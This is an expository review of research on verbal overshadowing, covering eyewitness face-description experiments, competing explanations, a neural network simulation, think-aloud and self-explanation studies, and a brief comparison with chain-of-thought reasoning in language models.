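# Verbal overshadowing and how putting implicit skills into words changes performance

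## What it means to put a skill into words

Psychologists use the term "verbal overshadowing" when people perform worse on a non-verbal task after describing what the task depends on. Consider a witness to a robbery. She saw the robber, a stranger, for under a minute, but she could perhaps pick his photograph out from among seven others. As *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (2026) outlines, the police first ask for a description, which they use to find a suspect and put the lineup together. She therefore spends some minutes describing his hair, his build and the shape of his jaw before she looks at any photographs.

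Describing something might sharpen a person's memory of it, blur it or leave it unchanged. Psychologists first tested this with faces, then with wines, jams, puzzles and practised movements. More recently, computer scientists have studied a related question in AI models, which can answer either immediately or after writing out some reasoning.

### Doing something and saying how

Recognising the man and describing him are separate abilities, and the witness may be good at the first and poor at the second. English has words for most parts of a face but few for how the parts fit together, so an accurate description (white, about thirty, brown hair, narrow chin) fits many men whom she would never mistake for the robber. The same problem arises whenever people can perceive differences that they lack the words to describe. A regular wine drinker may be able to tell two reds apart but say only that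 one is smoother. In their research review *Why do words hurt?*, Chin and Schooler (2008) describe untrained wine drinkers as able to taste more than they can put into words.

Verbalization means putting a perception, memory, judgement or skill into words, whether aloud, in writing or in a model's output.

Implicit learning, a narrower idea than non-verbal knowledge, means coming to respond correctly to a pattern without intending to learn it and without being able to state it fully. Children learn the grammar of their first language this way. In the laboratory, psychologists use an artificial grammar, a set of hidden transition rules that generates letter strings. The rules can be drawn as a map of points joined by one-way arrows, each labelled with a letter, so that a path from the entrance to the exit spells a string. In a made-up grammar with five arrows, T leads from the entrance to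 point A, V from the entrance to point B, S from A back to A, X from A to B, and P from B to the exit. TXP, TSSXP and VP obey this grammar, but TSP breaks it because no P leaves A. Learners see a set of valid strings, but never the map, and then sort new strings into those that fit and those that don't. According to studies cited in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), people can do this without being able to say what they based their choices on.

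The word "fully" in the definition allows for partial knowledge. A learner might notice that no string starts with P and still not know the other rules. The witness probably hasn't learned the robber's face implicitly, since she may well have stared at him on purpose. She resembles the grammar learner only in that she can do more than she can say.

### Four requests that look alike

Chin and Schooler's review counts describing a face, giving reasons for liking a jam, and thinking aloud while solving a puzzle all as verbalization. These are rather different tasks, and some of the disagreement in the field comes from treating them as the same.

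The witness's task is to describe a stimulus. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) repeated, across 31 laboratories, a bank-robbery experiment from *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990). The instructions began, "Please describe the appearance of the bank robber in as much detail as possible." Participants also had to describe all his different facial features, include everything they could think of, and write for five full minutes. They were reminded after three minutes to keep going. A participant who had run out of things to write by then still had two minutes to fill, and might well start to guess.

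Thinking aloud means saying one's thoughts as they occur, without describing or explaining them. Website designers use it to find out where visitors get stuck. A University of Edinburgh script for such a test tells participants, "Just act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself loudly," and asks them not to plan or explain what they say. This takes practice, because most people start explaining themselves to whoever is listening. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, therefore recommend warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. They expect to hear fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". A listener who knows the method can follow the calculation (24 × 6 is 144, and 24 × 30 is 720), but the speaker isn't trying to explain it.

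People have to do more when they are asked to explain or give reasons. In a study of strawberry jams that Chin and Schooler recount, some participants tasted the jams and then had to list and analyse their reasons for liking or disliking each one. A person can like a jam without having attended to any reason, and then has to come up with one. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, warn that for many activities people's reasons may not be available to them directly, or at all. Teachers make a similar but milder request when they ask students to explain a worked example to themselves as they read. In this kind of self-explanation, students explain the material, whereas the jam tasters had to explain their own preferences.

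In a rule-search instruction, the experimenter tells learners that the material, such as strings from an artificial grammar, follows rules and that they should look for them. Unlike the other requests, this one usually comes before or during learning, when learners have no skill yet to put into words. Learners can also search for rules silently, so comparing them with learners who got no such instruction tests the effect of a different aim as much as the effect of words.

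Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much work a person must do to put what she is attending to into words. At Level 1, she voices thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, she translates something non-verbal, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, she has to filter her thoughts for a particular kind of content, as when a driver must report every traffic hazard she perceives, or generate content she would not otherwise have attended to. Thinking aloud belongs at Levels 1 and 2, and giving reasons at Level 3. An instruction to describe every feature of a robber for five minutes probably moves the task from Level 2, turning a picture into words, to Level 3, because few witnesses would otherwise attend to details such as the robber's ears. Searching for a rule doesn't fit the scale well, because it changes the task itself and may involve no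 report.

Reports at any of these levels can also differ in timing. A concurrent report comes while the person is doing the task. A retrospective report comes afterwards, when she must rely on memory and may fill the gaps by inference. In an example from Ericsson and Simon, someone who has solved a problem is asked whether she used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because she could say it without recalling anything about how she solved the problem. If she names a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence about her solution, it is more likely that she remembers using it.

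### How the experiments work

In most experiments on describing, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that verbalizes or a control group that spends the same time on something unrelated. Everyone then takes the same test.

In the version by Alogna and colleagues, students aged 18 to 25 watched a 44-second film of a bank robbery. They knew the study was about perception and memory, but not that it would include a recognition test. One group then described the robber for five minutes while the other listed countries and their capitals. Both groups also did a crossword for 20 minutes. At the end, everyone saw the same eight faces, either picked one as the robber or answered "not present", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

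Random assignment makes it unlikely that the describers already had worse memories for faces. The 1990 study tested people in small groups and put everyone in a group into the same condition, so one noisy session could have lowered the scores in that condition. The later protocol assigned people individually.

The control task has to last as long as the description because memory fades with time. It also keeps the control group busy, since people with five empty minutes might spend them picturing the robber. Because listing capitals is also a writing task, a difference between the groups can't come from the act of writing. But the describers keep the robber in mind for five extra minutes and the capital-listers do not, so any difference between them reflects recalling him as well as putting him into words.

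Timing needed as much care as the control task. Alogna and colleagues ran two rounds because the first had the tasks in the wrong order. In that round, participants described the robber straight after the film, then did the crossword, then saw the lineup. The organisers had meant to copy the main 1990 experiment, in which the filler task came before the description, and one of the laboratories noticed the reversal. In the second round, 22 laboratories put the crossword before the description and showed the lineup immediately after it.

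The order of the tasks matters because the effect of a description might wear off during a crossword, or it might depend on how far the memory has faded when the person begins to describe. Swapping the tasks changes both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so comparing the rounds can't separate these possibilities, as Alogna and colleagues acknowledge. The difference matters to the police because witnesses seldom describe a suspect moments before a lineup, but they nearly always describe him some time after the crime.

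Alogna and colleagues measured the effect as the percentage of correct identifications among describers minus the percentage in the control group. If 45 of 100 describers and 55 of 100 controls identified the robber, the difference would be minus 10 percentage points. That is a relative drop of 18 percent, so a phrase like "10 percent worse" is ambiguous. Because the robber was always in the lineup, a drop in correct identifications could mean that describers were worse at telling him from the others (poorer discriminability) or that they wanted more evidence before choosing anyone (a stricter response criterion).

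Studies of thinking aloud use a simpler comparison, between people who talk while doing a task and people who do it in silence. Reactivity is any change in performance, for better or worse, caused by asking people for a verbal report.

### The same requests put to a model

A language model, the kind of program behind AI chat services, produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing intermediate steps. For example, a user types 24 × 36 and the model writes 864. In chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The user adds an instruction such as "think step-by-step", and the model writes that 24 × 6 is 144, that 24 × 30 is 720, and that the total is 864. The answer now depends on those steps, so a mistake in them can carry over into the answer.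 Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can also work either way.

A model's chain-of-thought reads like a transcript of a person thinking aloud. But users ask for chain-of-thought to get a better answer, while psychologists who ask people to think aloud want the thinking to go on as it would in silence.

Experiments on models are easier than experiments on people in one respect. A researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without step-by-step reasoning, starting fresh each time, whereas a witness who has described a face can't undo the description. The comparison is less clean for models with step-by-step reasoning built in. Liu and colleagues could not remove it from OpenAI's o1-preview, so they had to use GPT-4o as a stand-in for the direct answers.

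A model self-explanation is a model's account of why it acts, or acted, in a certain way. Suppose a model has recommended one of two job applicants and the user asks, "Why did you choose her?" The reply can't change that recommendation, but it becomes part of the text that the model's next answers depend on. If the user asks for the reasons first and the choice second, the explanation functions as a chain-of-thought. A fluent reason doesn't establish what produced the choice in either case, because a model could produce a plausible reason from the two applications alone. The same difficulty arises with the problem-solver who says yes, she used subgoals.

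### What people think words do

Some researchers think words displace non-verbal knowledge, either because the description competes with the original memory or because describing makes a person process feature by feature, which suits the later test poorly. Others think words change caution or strategy, so that a witness who has just struggled to describe a face becomes more reluctant to choose anyone, even though her memory of the face is as good as before. Ericsson and Simon hold that merely reporting one's thoughts is harmless, but that explaining them changes the thinking, usually for the better.

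These positions conflict less than they appear to, since the first two developed largely around descriptions of faces and the last around people solving problems aloud. Each could be right about its own cases. They do conflict over puzzles whose solution seems to come suddenly. If the thoughts that lead to the solution are not verbal, even plain thinking aloud might interfere with them, which Ericsson and Simon's view gives no reason to expect.

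## The view that words displace what they cannot capture

Jonathan Schooler, the psychologist behind the 1990 robbery experiments, argues that putting an experience into words can make people lose access to the parts they have no words for. In *At a loss from words*, Schooler, Fiore and Brandimonte (1997) start from the premises that a memory of something seen or tasted may hold more than a person can say, and that language may still constrain what the person recalls. If both are true, describing the memory could make the unsaid part harder to recall. A witness who has written "brown hair, narrow chin" would go to the lineup thinking of hair and chins, when she needs to remember how the whole face looked.

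The view predicts that describing a memory will hurt performance when a task depends on something people can't put into words, and will do little or no harm when words are adequate. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler tested both predictions in 1990.

### The 1990 experiments

In the main experiment, participants described the robber 20 minutes after the film and immediately before the lineup. *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2017) gives identification rates of 64 percent in the control group and 39 percent among those who described him.

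The abstract of *Registered Replication Report*, the 2014 replication by Alogna and colleagues, describes the describers as "25% worse", which is a difference in percentage points. The relative loss is larger, because the describers made only about three correct identifications for every five in the control group. They still remembered something of the face, since they did better than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight photographs.

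In another of the experiments, participants described the robber straight after the film and saw the lineup 20 minutes later. In the control group, 71 percent identified him correctly, compared with 49 percent of the describers. The harm seemed to outlast a 20-minute break, though the 2014 replication found a much smaller difference with the tasks in this order.

Neither result shows that a lack of words causes the impairment, because several minutes of effortful recall might damage any memory or tire people out. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler therefore also tested memory for colours and for a spoken statement. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) reports that describing impaired memory for colours, as it had for faces, but marginally improved memory for the statement. *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift* (Schooler, 2002) explains that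 the statement was something the robber said. A person can call a colour "greenish blue", but that name fits many neighbouring shades and doesn't identify the one she saw. She loses little by repeating a sentence, because it already consists of words.

The contrast counts against tiredness as an explanation, but a face and a sentence differ in many ways besides how easily people can put them into words. Schooler cites a closer comparison from a study he ran with Stephen Fiore, which tested two kinds of memory for the same map. Participants who described the map after studying it became worse at recalling the straight-line distances between places, but no worse at recalling the routes. Directions such as "take a left at the house" describe a route well, whereas people find it hard to say how a whole layout fits together.

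The last of the 1990 findings is that limiting the time for recognition reduced the harm from describing. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) explain the reasoning behind the test in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*. If a witness recalls her accurate visual memory first and a version biased by her description second, she should do better when she has to choose before the second version comes to mind. On this reading, the original memory was still there, but describers who took their time relied on the biased version instead.

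### Two ways a description could do harm

Schooler first explained these results with recoding interference, the hypothesis that the description competes with the original memory. When the witness describes the robber, she creates a verbal record from her visual memory of him. The verbal record is cruder and parts of it may be wrong, especially if she guessed. At the lineup, both records come to mind. If the robber's nose is slightly crooked but she wrote "straight nose", her description matches the straight-nosed man beside him better than the robber she remembers seeing.

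Psychologists disagree about what happens to a visual memory after someone describes it in words. Brandimonte and colleagues think that it survives alongside the verbal record, so that the right cue can bring it back. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the description makes the visual memory itself less accurate.

Schooler came to prefer the explanation that describing a face causes a processing shift, which leaves the memory intact but changes how the witness uses it. She first saw the robber's face as a whole, including how its parts fit together, which psychologists call configural processing. To describe him, she has to describe his features one by one. She is still thinking this way when she sees the lineup, so she compares noses and chins, which helps little if several of the men have similar ones.

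Schooler's full term for this, a "transfer inappropriate processing shift", refers to an older finding that people remember best when they process the material at the test as they did when they learned it. In an earlier version of the theory, he and his colleagues proposed that recalling the describable details suppressed the others. By 2002 he had dropped that claim and suggested instead that language areas of the brain might draw activity away from areas that process whole faces. He presents this as speculation, and none of the behavioural experiments tests it directly.

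Both hypotheses can explain why a witness benefits from choosing quickly. Recoding interference attributes the benefit to the order in which the two records come to mind, while the processing shift attributes it to a hurried witness having less opportunity to check features one by one. But the hypotheses make different predictions about bad descriptions, descriptions of somebody else, and how a witness might recover.

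### Whether a worse description does more harm

If the description competes with the memory, its content should matter. A witness who wrote "straight nose" about a crooked one should do worse than a witness who got the nose right. If describing a face only puts the witness into the wrong mode of processing, a perfect description could hurt as much as a poor one, and the harm should depend on how long and how intensively the witness described the face.

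Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, cite an experiment by Meissner, Brigham and Kelley as evidence for recoding interference. Some participants had to describe a face as fully as they could, even when unsure. Others were warned not to write anything they weren't confident about. Overshadowing was weaker in the group that received the warning, and people who gave more accurate descriptions also recognised the face more often.

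Schooler interprets the same experiment differently. The participants who had to keep going filled a whole page, so they described more as well as guessed more, and more describing should produce a bigger shift. This explains the difference between the groups but not the link between accuracy and recognition. However, several other studies, including the 1990 one, found no such link, and neither did *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, a later study of young witnesses.

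The correlation between description quality and recognition would be weak evidence for recoding interference even if every study found it. A person who got a good look at the robber will probably both describe him well and recognise him, even if describing him had no effect on the memory. A better test would give descriptions of different quality to people whose memories are equally good.

Schooler also uses the amount of description to explain why some experiments found no overshadowing. In one, participants completed a 31-item checklist of facial features instead of writing freely, and he suggests that this involved too little verbal analysis to cause a shift. The explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result. He did the same with a finding that seemed to contradict his theory. MacLin found that recognition was impaired when people said which famous faces the target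 resembled, which sounds like a judgement of the whole face. Schooler replied that the instructions encouraged people to see the face as a combination of several celebrities, and so to break it into parts. Because the theory can be fitted to such results so easily after the fact, testing it requires predictions made in advance.

### Describing somebody else

Suppose the witness describes her father before she sees the lineup. If verbal overshadowing comes from recoding interference, this should do no harm unless she confuses the two men, because she has written nothing about the robber. If it comes from a processing shift, describing her father should make her worse at recognizing the robber, because she still has to describe a face feature by feature.

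Chad Dodson, Marcia Johnson and Schooler ran this test in 1997. Participants became worse at recognising the target after describing either a parent's face or a face of the opposite sex. Schooler adds that people who had seen two faces and described only one had more trouble recognising both.

Charity Brown and Toby Lloyd-Jones found that describing a face can also impair recognition of things that were not described. Their participants saw twelve faces and described only the last one, and their recognition of the other eleven suffered as well. In another experiment, describing a single face made people worse at recognising cars. Nakabayashi, Burton and colleagues, in *Dissociating positive and negative influences of verbal processing*, contrast the car result with a study by Westerman and Larsen, whose participants watched a man break into a car. Describing the man and the car impaired recognition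 of the man but not of the car. Nakabayashi and colleagues suggest that one car is easy to recognise by some distinctive feature, whereas telling apart a series of similar cars is more like telling faces apart.

These results are the strongest evidence for the processing shift. But it explains another of Dodson and his colleagues' findings less well. Some participants read another person's description of the target without writing one themselves, and their recognition was also worse. The shift can explain this only if reading a description of a face, like writing one, makes people look for separate features such as the nose and chin.

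The experimenters then warned some participants, at the time of the test, that they might have competing memories of the face. The warning removed the harm for those who had read someone else's description, but it did not help those who had written their own and may have made them worse. Since a warning was enough to help the readers, they had probably been confusing what they read with what they saw, which is a form of recoding interference. The writers' trouble could be a shift in processing, which sorting through their memories would not reverse. But they drew their descriptions from their own visual memories, so they may have found the two harder to separate than the readers did. The experiment is good evidence that a description can do harm in more than one way, but it leaves less clear which way was at work in the writers.

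### Getting the memory back

If a description has overwritten the visual memory, nothing the witness does before the lineup should restore it. If the visual and verbal records coexist, a cue that favours the visual one should help, and Brandimonte and colleagues used visual cues to weaken overshadowing in memory for shapes. The processing-shift account predicts that even an activity unrelated to the face will help, as long as it gets the witness out of verbal processing.

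In an experiment that Schooler discusses, Kimberly Finger had participants describe a face and then either listen to music or work through a maze before the test. Both activities entirely removed the harm from describing the face. Music contains no information about the face, so it can't have corrected anyone's description, which makes the result hard to reconcile with overwriting. The result doesn't rule out coexisting records, because a few minutes of music might also make the description less likely to come to mind.

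Time alone doesn't seem to be enough. In the study of children, a delay with nothing to do brought no recovery, and the authors suggest that Finger's music and mazes worked because they occupied people. The filler task in 1990 was a crossword, which is verbal, so the processing shift could explain why the describers in the second arrangement were still 22 points behind after 20 minutes. But the 2014 replication also used a crossword and found a far smaller difference, which makes that explanation less convincing.

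Other experiments tried to produce the harm without any describing. Neil Macrae and Helen Lewis showed people the robbery film and then a series of large letters made up of many small ones, such as a big H built from little S's. People who had to attend to the small letters did worse than controls at recognising the robber, much as describers do, while people who attended to the large letters did better. The result was one of Schooler's reasons for giving up the idea of suppression during recall, since looking at letters doesn't require anyone to recall the robber. He cautions that although attending to details can harm face recognition, describing might harm it in a different way. Nobody had checked, he points out, whether looking at the large letters would undo the effect of a description.

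If describing a face disrupts whole-face processing, it should most impair recognition of the faces people are best at recognizing. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, found that describing impaired White participants' recognition of White faces, which they treat as the participants' area of expertise, but not of African American faces. Recoding interference could explain this only with an extra assumption, for instance that the participants described White faces less accurately. A research proposal listed on Grantome, a database of grants, extends the idea to upside-down faces. People can't easily process these as wholes, so describing them should not impair recognition and might even help.

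### A computer model of the impairment

Hatano and colleagues set out to show that recoding interference can explain even the findings that Schooler cites against it. They built a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the links between many simple units, and trained it on simplified pictures of faces. Combining four kinds of eyes, four noses and four mouths gave 64 faces. The network had only two labels for each feature, so "drooping eyes" covered both big and small drooping eyes. A complete description such as "drooping eyes, long nose, thick lips" therefore fitted eight different faces.

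The network receives a blurred picture of a face and has to produce a sharp one. All the information passes through a middle layer of only 20 units, which also connects to the six units that stand for the labels. Hatano and colleagues trained the network on 32 of the faces and kept the other 32 as new faces for the test. The network learned to sharpen the pictures, label the features, and produce a picture from labels alone.

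To measure recognition, they treated the network's decisiveness as a sign of familiarity. Each unit in the output picture has an activity *a* between 0 (white) and 1 (black), and its score is

*a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) + 1.

The score is 0 when *a* is 0.5, about 0.53 when *a* is 0.9, and close to 1 when *a* is nearly 0 or 1. A face counted as "old" if the average over the whole picture exceeded 0.942, a cut-off the researchers chose to bring the network's accuracy close to that of people. Without any description, the network classified all the trained faces as old and rejected 30 percent of the new ones, for an accuracy of 65 percent.

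The simulation imitated a description by switching on some of the network's label units before the picture was shown. The labels pull the middle layer towards the pattern for a trained face that fits them. If a new face with the same labels then appears, the layer can get stuck near that pattern, and the network falsely identifies the new face as the trained one.

| Labels switched on before the test | Correct old/new judgements |
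|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| All three fit both the old and the new faces | 50% |
| The labels fit the old faces but not the new ones | 66% |
| The labels fit neither, and go off before the test | 50% |
| Two of three fit the old faces, one of three fits the new | 54% |
| One of three fits the old faces, none fits the new | 62% |

Half the faces were old, so guessing would score 50 percent. The fourth row corresponds to describing an unrelated face, such as a parent's. The network did as badly there as in the second row, although it has no separate verbal mode to shift into.

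The model may also explain why so many studies found no link between the accuracy of a description and recognition. In the second, fifth and sixth rows, the description of the old face gets steadily worse, from three correct labels to one, yet recognition improves from 50 to 62 percent because the labels also fit the new faces less and less. Recognition in the model depends on how well the description of the target fits the distractors, the other faces in the test, but researchers had scored descriptions only against the target. If the model is right, a witness who has described a face should do worst with a lineup in which every man fits her description.

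Some human evidence supports this. Shinji Kitagami, who co-authored the model, had earlier found overshadowing when the distractors resembled the target but not when they looked different. Schooler explains this differently, arguing that similar distractors force people to rely on the whole face. A sharper test would score how well each witness's description fits every face in the lineup, then check whether witnesses who choose wrongly tend to pick the distractor that best fits their own description.

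The model's results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that pictures and words share one small layer, so activity in one must disturb the other. The labels also have to be coarser than the pictures, or a description would single out one face. The researchers decided by hand when to switch the labels off. They left them on when simulating a description of the target, because people presumably go on believing what they wrote, and switched them off for an unrelated face. The cut-off stayed at 0.942 throughout. In the second row, all five versions of the network scored 50 percent, the score a network would get by calling every face old. A stricter cut-off might have improved the result.

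The model's test also comes immediately after the description, and Hatano and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles priming, in which something a person has just encountered affects her response to the next thing. None of their simulations includes a 20-minute delay or anything like Finger's music. They have shown that recoding interference could produce the harm from describing an unrelated face, so that finding is no longer decisive evidence against recoding interference. But the network does badly in this case because its middle layer is still in a state left over from the description, which is rather close to the carry-over Schooler had in mind.

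### When describing helps

Brown and Lloyd-Jones, who found that describing one face could harm recognition of many others, also found that describing faces could improve recognition. In experiments from 2005 and 2006, participants saw a series of faces, each briefly, and wrote a description of each one as soon as it disappeared. In the recognition test that followed, they did better than people who had described nothing, an effect psychologists call verbal facilitation. It appeared both when participants described personality, weight and face shape and when they described isolated features. Nakabayashi and colleagues attribute it to distinctiveness, since describing each face seems to make it stand out more from the others in memory.

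Schooler's view can partly explain this. The processing shift does harm when the way people process faces at the test doesn't match the way they learned them. If someone describes every face while learning the set, a verbal frame of mind at the test matches her learning more closely. Recoding interference also allows for a benefit, because a description that fits the target and none of the distractors should help. In the model, such labels increased the difference in familiarity between old and new faces, although accuracy at the fixed cut-off hardly changed.

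The benefit from describing isolated features is harder to explain as a processing shift. If breaking a face into separate features were harmful in itself, these participants should have done worse. The explanation must therefore include more detail about when people describe the face and what they do next.

Another difference is that many experiments that found facilitation showed the same photograph at learning and at test, whereas almost all the overshadowing experiments used different views of the face. Noting a shadow on the left cheek helps people recognise the same photograph but may mislead them when the view changes. Nakabayashi and colleagues therefore used identical pictures at learning and at test, with other photographs of the same person or building as distractors. Describing aloud during learning helped people recognise buildings but not faces. Describing a single item from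 memory after learning impaired recognition of both, but only when the faces and buildings were unfamiliar. A change of photograph therefore can't be the whole cause of overshadowing, because recognition was impaired even when the photograph stayed the same.

In the same experiments, some participants kept repeating a meaningless sound such as "la" while they learned, which is meant to block inner speech. This impaired their recognition of faces but not of buildings. People may therefore talk to themselves silently when they learn a face, and benefit from it. Schooler treats face recognition as largely wordless. If silent speech normally contributes to it, he can't explain the harm from describing a face simply by saying that words play no part in recognizing one.

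## The view that thinking aloud is harmless and explaining helps

Ericsson and Simon took up verbalization as a question about research methods. In 1980, many psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. One worry was that asking people to report their thoughts might change those thoughts, so a recording of someone solving a puzzle aloud would not show how people solve puzzles silently. Ericsson and Simon replied that reporting changes people's thinking only when the request makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored.

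### What a person has available to report

Their theory relies on a standard picture of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four, and long-term memory holds what she has learned. She can report what is in short-term memory or what she can bring back into it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might have "315" in short-term memory at one point and "765" later, and she can report either number, but she can't say how she got from 7 times 5 to 35, because the answer just came to her.

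Similarly, Ericsson and Simon hold that people generally recognise a familiar face without its separate features entering short-term memory. With practice, many steps of other skills also stop entering short-term memory. A beginner attends to each step, but an expert performs many of them automatically, so she is faster and has less to report.

This leads to a different prediction for each level. At Level 1, the person's thoughts are already in words. Saying them adds nothing to what she attends to, so it should neither change her work nor slow it down. At Level 2, she has to find words for an image or a position on a board. This takes time, and she may leave things out when the task gets hard, but she still attends to largely the same things in the same order. She should therefore work more slowly but be right about as often as when she works silently. At Level 3, she has to add new material,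 such as a reason for each move, which can affect her next thought. Her thinking should therefore change, but the theory doesn't predict whether the change will help.

The effect of explaining depends largely on what a person would have attended to anyway. In a study by Brehmer, people predicted a number from the length of a line, and some had to describe their rule after each prediction, clearly enough for someone else to use it. Describing the rule had no detectable effect. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the task was so simple that people were already working the number out consciously. Baranowski's participants were psychologists making clinical judgements, a skill they had practised for years. When an experimenter asked them to explain themselves, they took two or three times as long. They were also less consistent with their own earlier judgements than colleagues who worked in silence,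 which suggests that they had begun to weigh the evidence differently.

### Testing whether thinking aloud changes anything

Karpf ran one of the better early tests. His participants saw pairs of letters that differed in size, colour, border and other features, and had to work out which feature marked the correct letter. Karpf matched two groups on ten initial problems, then had 40 people think aloud during the next 15 while 20 worked in silence. The groups solved about the same number, but the people thinking aloud took about 50 percent longer. On five final problems, which everyone did in silence, the groups again did equally well. The theory predicts these results at Level 2, for pictures that people can easily put into words.

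Mental arithmetic comes closer to Level 1. Dansereau and Gregg had one person multiply numbers in his head and say every step aloud, and they urged him to talk whenever he fell silent. He was no slower than when he worked silently. But in later work by Dansereau, two of the faster calculators reported that, with practice, saying everything interfered with retrieving information. Their reports may have been wrong, and there was no silent condition to check them against, but they don't fit the idea that Level 1 talk is harmless.

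Ericsson's own study of the 8-puzzle, in which players move numbered tiles into a target arrangement, also had mixed results. People who thought aloud reached the same subgoals as silent players and explored similar sequences of moves, but they needed more moves on the first few problems. The silent players may have planned further ahead. They also worked alone and typed their moves into a computer, while those who thought aloud told an experimenter which tile to move. Ericsson and Simon reasonably attribute the difference to procedural details like these, but the same details also make the study weak evidence for the theory.

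In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best published a much larger test that combined 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who verbalized during a task with people who did it in silence. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was a correlation of −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The result held when they allowed for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than those who worked in silence. Every kind of verbalization tended to slow people down.

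Psychologists still use think-aloud methods. For instance, *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026) is about how reading differs between people and within the same person.

An average effect near zero could combine tasks in which talking helps with tasks in which it hurts. Fox and Charness found in 2010 that thinking aloud improved older adults' performance on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. The gains were 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations in two experiments, but thinking aloud didn't improve their performance on the other tasks. If people who think aloud only say what they are already attending to, it isn't obvious why it should help anyone this much.

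Defenders of the theory also risk circular reasoning. Ericsson and Simon suggest that when verbalizing changes how someone performs, researchers can use the change as a clue to how she does the task. But if a think-aloud experiment finds an effect, a defender could always conclude that the participants must have been working at Level 3. A similar problem arose in 1998, when Smagorinsky argued that putting thoughts into speech develops them further. Ericsson and Simon answered that the transcripts he relied on contained descriptions and explanations meant for a listener, and so didn't count as thinking aloud. They may well have been right, since anyone can check a transcript for explanations. But to test the theory fairly, researchers have to classify studies by their instructions before looking at the results. The 2011 meta-analysis is better evidence than the exchange with Smagorinsky because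 it compares kinds of instruction across many studies. Still, Ericsson co-wrote it, and it would be good if people with no stake in the theory classified the borderline cases.

### Why giving reasons can help

The classic evidence for Level 3 comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith trained people on versions with two to five disks and made some of them give a reason for every move. Those who gave reasons found shorter solutions during training, and afterwards they solved a six-disk version in fewer moves and less time than those who hadn't. Gagné and Smith also told some participants to look for a general principle behind the puzzles, but this made no difference to how well they solved the six-disk version.

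The benefit seems to have come from giving reasons, not from saying them aloud. In a follow-up, Wilder and Harvey found that people who gave their reasons silently did just as well as people who gave them aloud, and both groups needed fewer moves than a control group. All three groups took about equally long, so extra practice time can't explain the benefit. In a study of reasoning about figures, however, teenagers who said aloud how the figures were alike or different did better than teenagers who had to say it to themselves. Perhaps some of the silent group didn't do it, since an experimenter can't hear whether someone is following a silent instruction.

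Ericsson and Simon attribute the improvement to having to make oneself understood. A private thought can be as short as "no, the small one", but a listener needs to know which disk, which peg and why. The speaker has to spell this out, check that it makes sense and correct it if it doesn't. According to Ericsson and Simon, this pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies, because those are easier to explain. That helps with the Tower of Hanoi, which rewards an orderly plan, but it could hurt performance on a task where the best approach is hard to explain, if people drop that approach for one they can defend.

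### Students who explain to themselves

Textbooks often leave out the reasons for the steps in a worked example. A physics solution might treat a knot as the body on which the forces act without explaining why. Chi, Bassok and colleagues, in *Self-explanations* (1989), had eight college students read the relevant parts of an introductory physics text and then say what they understood as they went through three such examples. As Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues report in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), the four students who did best on later problems averaged 82 percent correct and had produced 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46 percent and had produced 2.8.

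The earlier study had only eight students and assigned no one to explain more or less, so it can't show that explaining caused the better scores. More able students might explain more. Chi and colleagues therefore ran the 1994 study as an experiment. Fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage about the heart and circulation, and had to explain what they understood after reading each sentence. Ten others read the passage twice. The students who had to explain improved more from a test before the reading to one after it. Those of them who explained the most all arrived at a correct model of the circulatory system, whereas many of the other students did not.

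The second reading was meant to make study times roughly equal, but Bisra (2020) points out in *Inducing self-explanation* that the explainers spent almost twice as long on the passage, about an hour more. Students who needed the extra time could also return for another session, and people tend to learn better when they spread their study out. The comparison between students who explained a lot and those who explained little has the same weakness as the 1989 study, because students were not randomly assigned to explain a lot or a little.

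One way explaining might help, apart from taking more time, is by exposing gaps. The passage on circulation described the valves in veins but didn't explain why the pulmonary vein has none. A student can read it twice without noticing the omission, but is more likely to notice if she has to explain how the parts work together. *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, a report on physics students, supports this idea. The good students judged more accurately than the poor ones whether they had understood a statement, and they usually began to explain it when they realised they hadn't. The poor students went back to the examples mainly to find one they could copy.

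Explaining can also connect a step to the principle behind it. In the 1989 study, the good students' explanations added the conditions under which each step applies. A student who works out that the forces on the knot must cancel because the knot is at rest can use the same step for a hanging sign. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a further analysis of how students learned from these examples, reports that students arrived at new general knowledge by explaining particular statements. This knowledge filled in principles they had only partly understood from the text. Explaining is useful in large part because learners look for general patterns, although this may mislead them when a pattern has exceptions. The transcripts show that successful students do these things, but they can't show how much each contributes to scores.

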